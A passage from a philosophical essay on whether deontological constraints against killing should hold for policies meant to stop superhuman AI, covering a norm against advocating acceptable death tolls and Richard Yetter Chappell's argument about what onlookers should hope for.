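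A norm against public advocacy, by contrast, would forbid people to argue that some number of deaths is an acceptable price for preventing superhuman AI, without settling whether the killing itself is wrong. If the forecast is right, the norm stops a person from campaigning for the policy but not from carrying it out. It would therefore restrain a writer much more than a government with a secret plan. It still has some merit, because public talk of acceptable death tolls could encourage an unstable person to act and make other governments distrust whoever is proposing a treaty.

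But people cannot object to a plan to sacrifice them if nobody states it. Officials who want to keep a strike proportionate also have to estimate how many people it might kill, and Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the allies should announce in advance what they would bomb. The norm would have to allow estimates and warnings while forbidding endorsements, and listeners sometimes mistake one for the other. Fearing such a misunderstanding, Yudkowsky deleted his own answer about how many people could be allowed to die.

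### Chappell's objection

Philosophers have long found constraints puzzling, even in cases that don't involve AI. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes a person who can prevent two others from each violating somebody's rights, but only by violating the rights of a third victim. Most people think it would be wrong for her to do this. Critics ask how it can be wrong to reduce the number of violations if violations are so bad. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends consequentialism, asks what everyone else should hope she does.

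Chappell's *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) describes a case in which five people are each about to murder somebody, and Protagonist can prevent all five murders by killing another innocent person. Deontologists say that he must not. In the abstract of a later talk, NTU's *Preference and Prevention* (2022), Chappell argues that if this constraint matters, we should generally want people to respect it, so we should prefer that Protagonist does nothing and the five intended victims die. But if Protagonist kills the innocent person anyway, that person is dead whatever happens next, so we should care a great deal whether the five intended victims survive. Chappell claims that nobody can consistently have both preferences.

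If each ordinary murder counts as one unit of badness, six murders are one unit worse than five. Suppose Protagonist kills his victim but fails to save the other five, so six people are dead. That is no worse than six ordinary murders, since he was at least trying to help. If he succeeds, the result is much more than one unit better than failure, because five more people are alive. Success is therefore more than one unit better than six murders, which makes it better than five, even though the deontologist was supposed to prefer the five murders.

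A deontologist could say that the failed attempt is worse than six ordinary murders because Protagonist used his victim as a tool. But it is hard to believe that wanting to save five people makes a murder worse. Many deontologists prefer to give up the idea that onlookers should want the constraint kept. On this view, which Chappell calls "quiet" deontology, the constraint limits what Protagonist may do, but everyone else may hope that he breaks it. Chappell thinks this is a strange morality to recommend, because people who hold it should hope that nobody else follows it.

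His objection is even stronger when extinction is certain. In the original example, the person Protagonist would kill has an excellent reason to want the constraint kept, because keeping it saves his life. But if an AI is about to kill everyone, a government that refuses to kill some people to stop it gives those people only a little more time.

The best reply is that the onlookers in Chappell's example know that the killing will save five people, whereas onlookers to a real policy know only that officials think it will save humanity. A quiet deontologist can hope for the best result and still want officials to obey the constraint, because officials who think a massacre is necessary will usually be wrong. Chappell largely accepts this. He thinks people should respect rights in practice and distrust their own calculations, and he denies only that constraints are basic moral truths. If his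 argument succeeds, it counts against treating the constraint as a moral absolute, but not against keeping it as a safeguard. The drawback of this reply is that it gives the deontologist the same reason as a consequentialist for urging the rule on other people, even if his reason for following it himself is different.

Chappell's argument also concerns onlookers with no strong personal interest in the outcome, and a policy that killed a billion people would leave few such people. If extinction was unlikely, most of the victims would have lived without the policy, so they and their families could reasonably want the government to obey the constraint.
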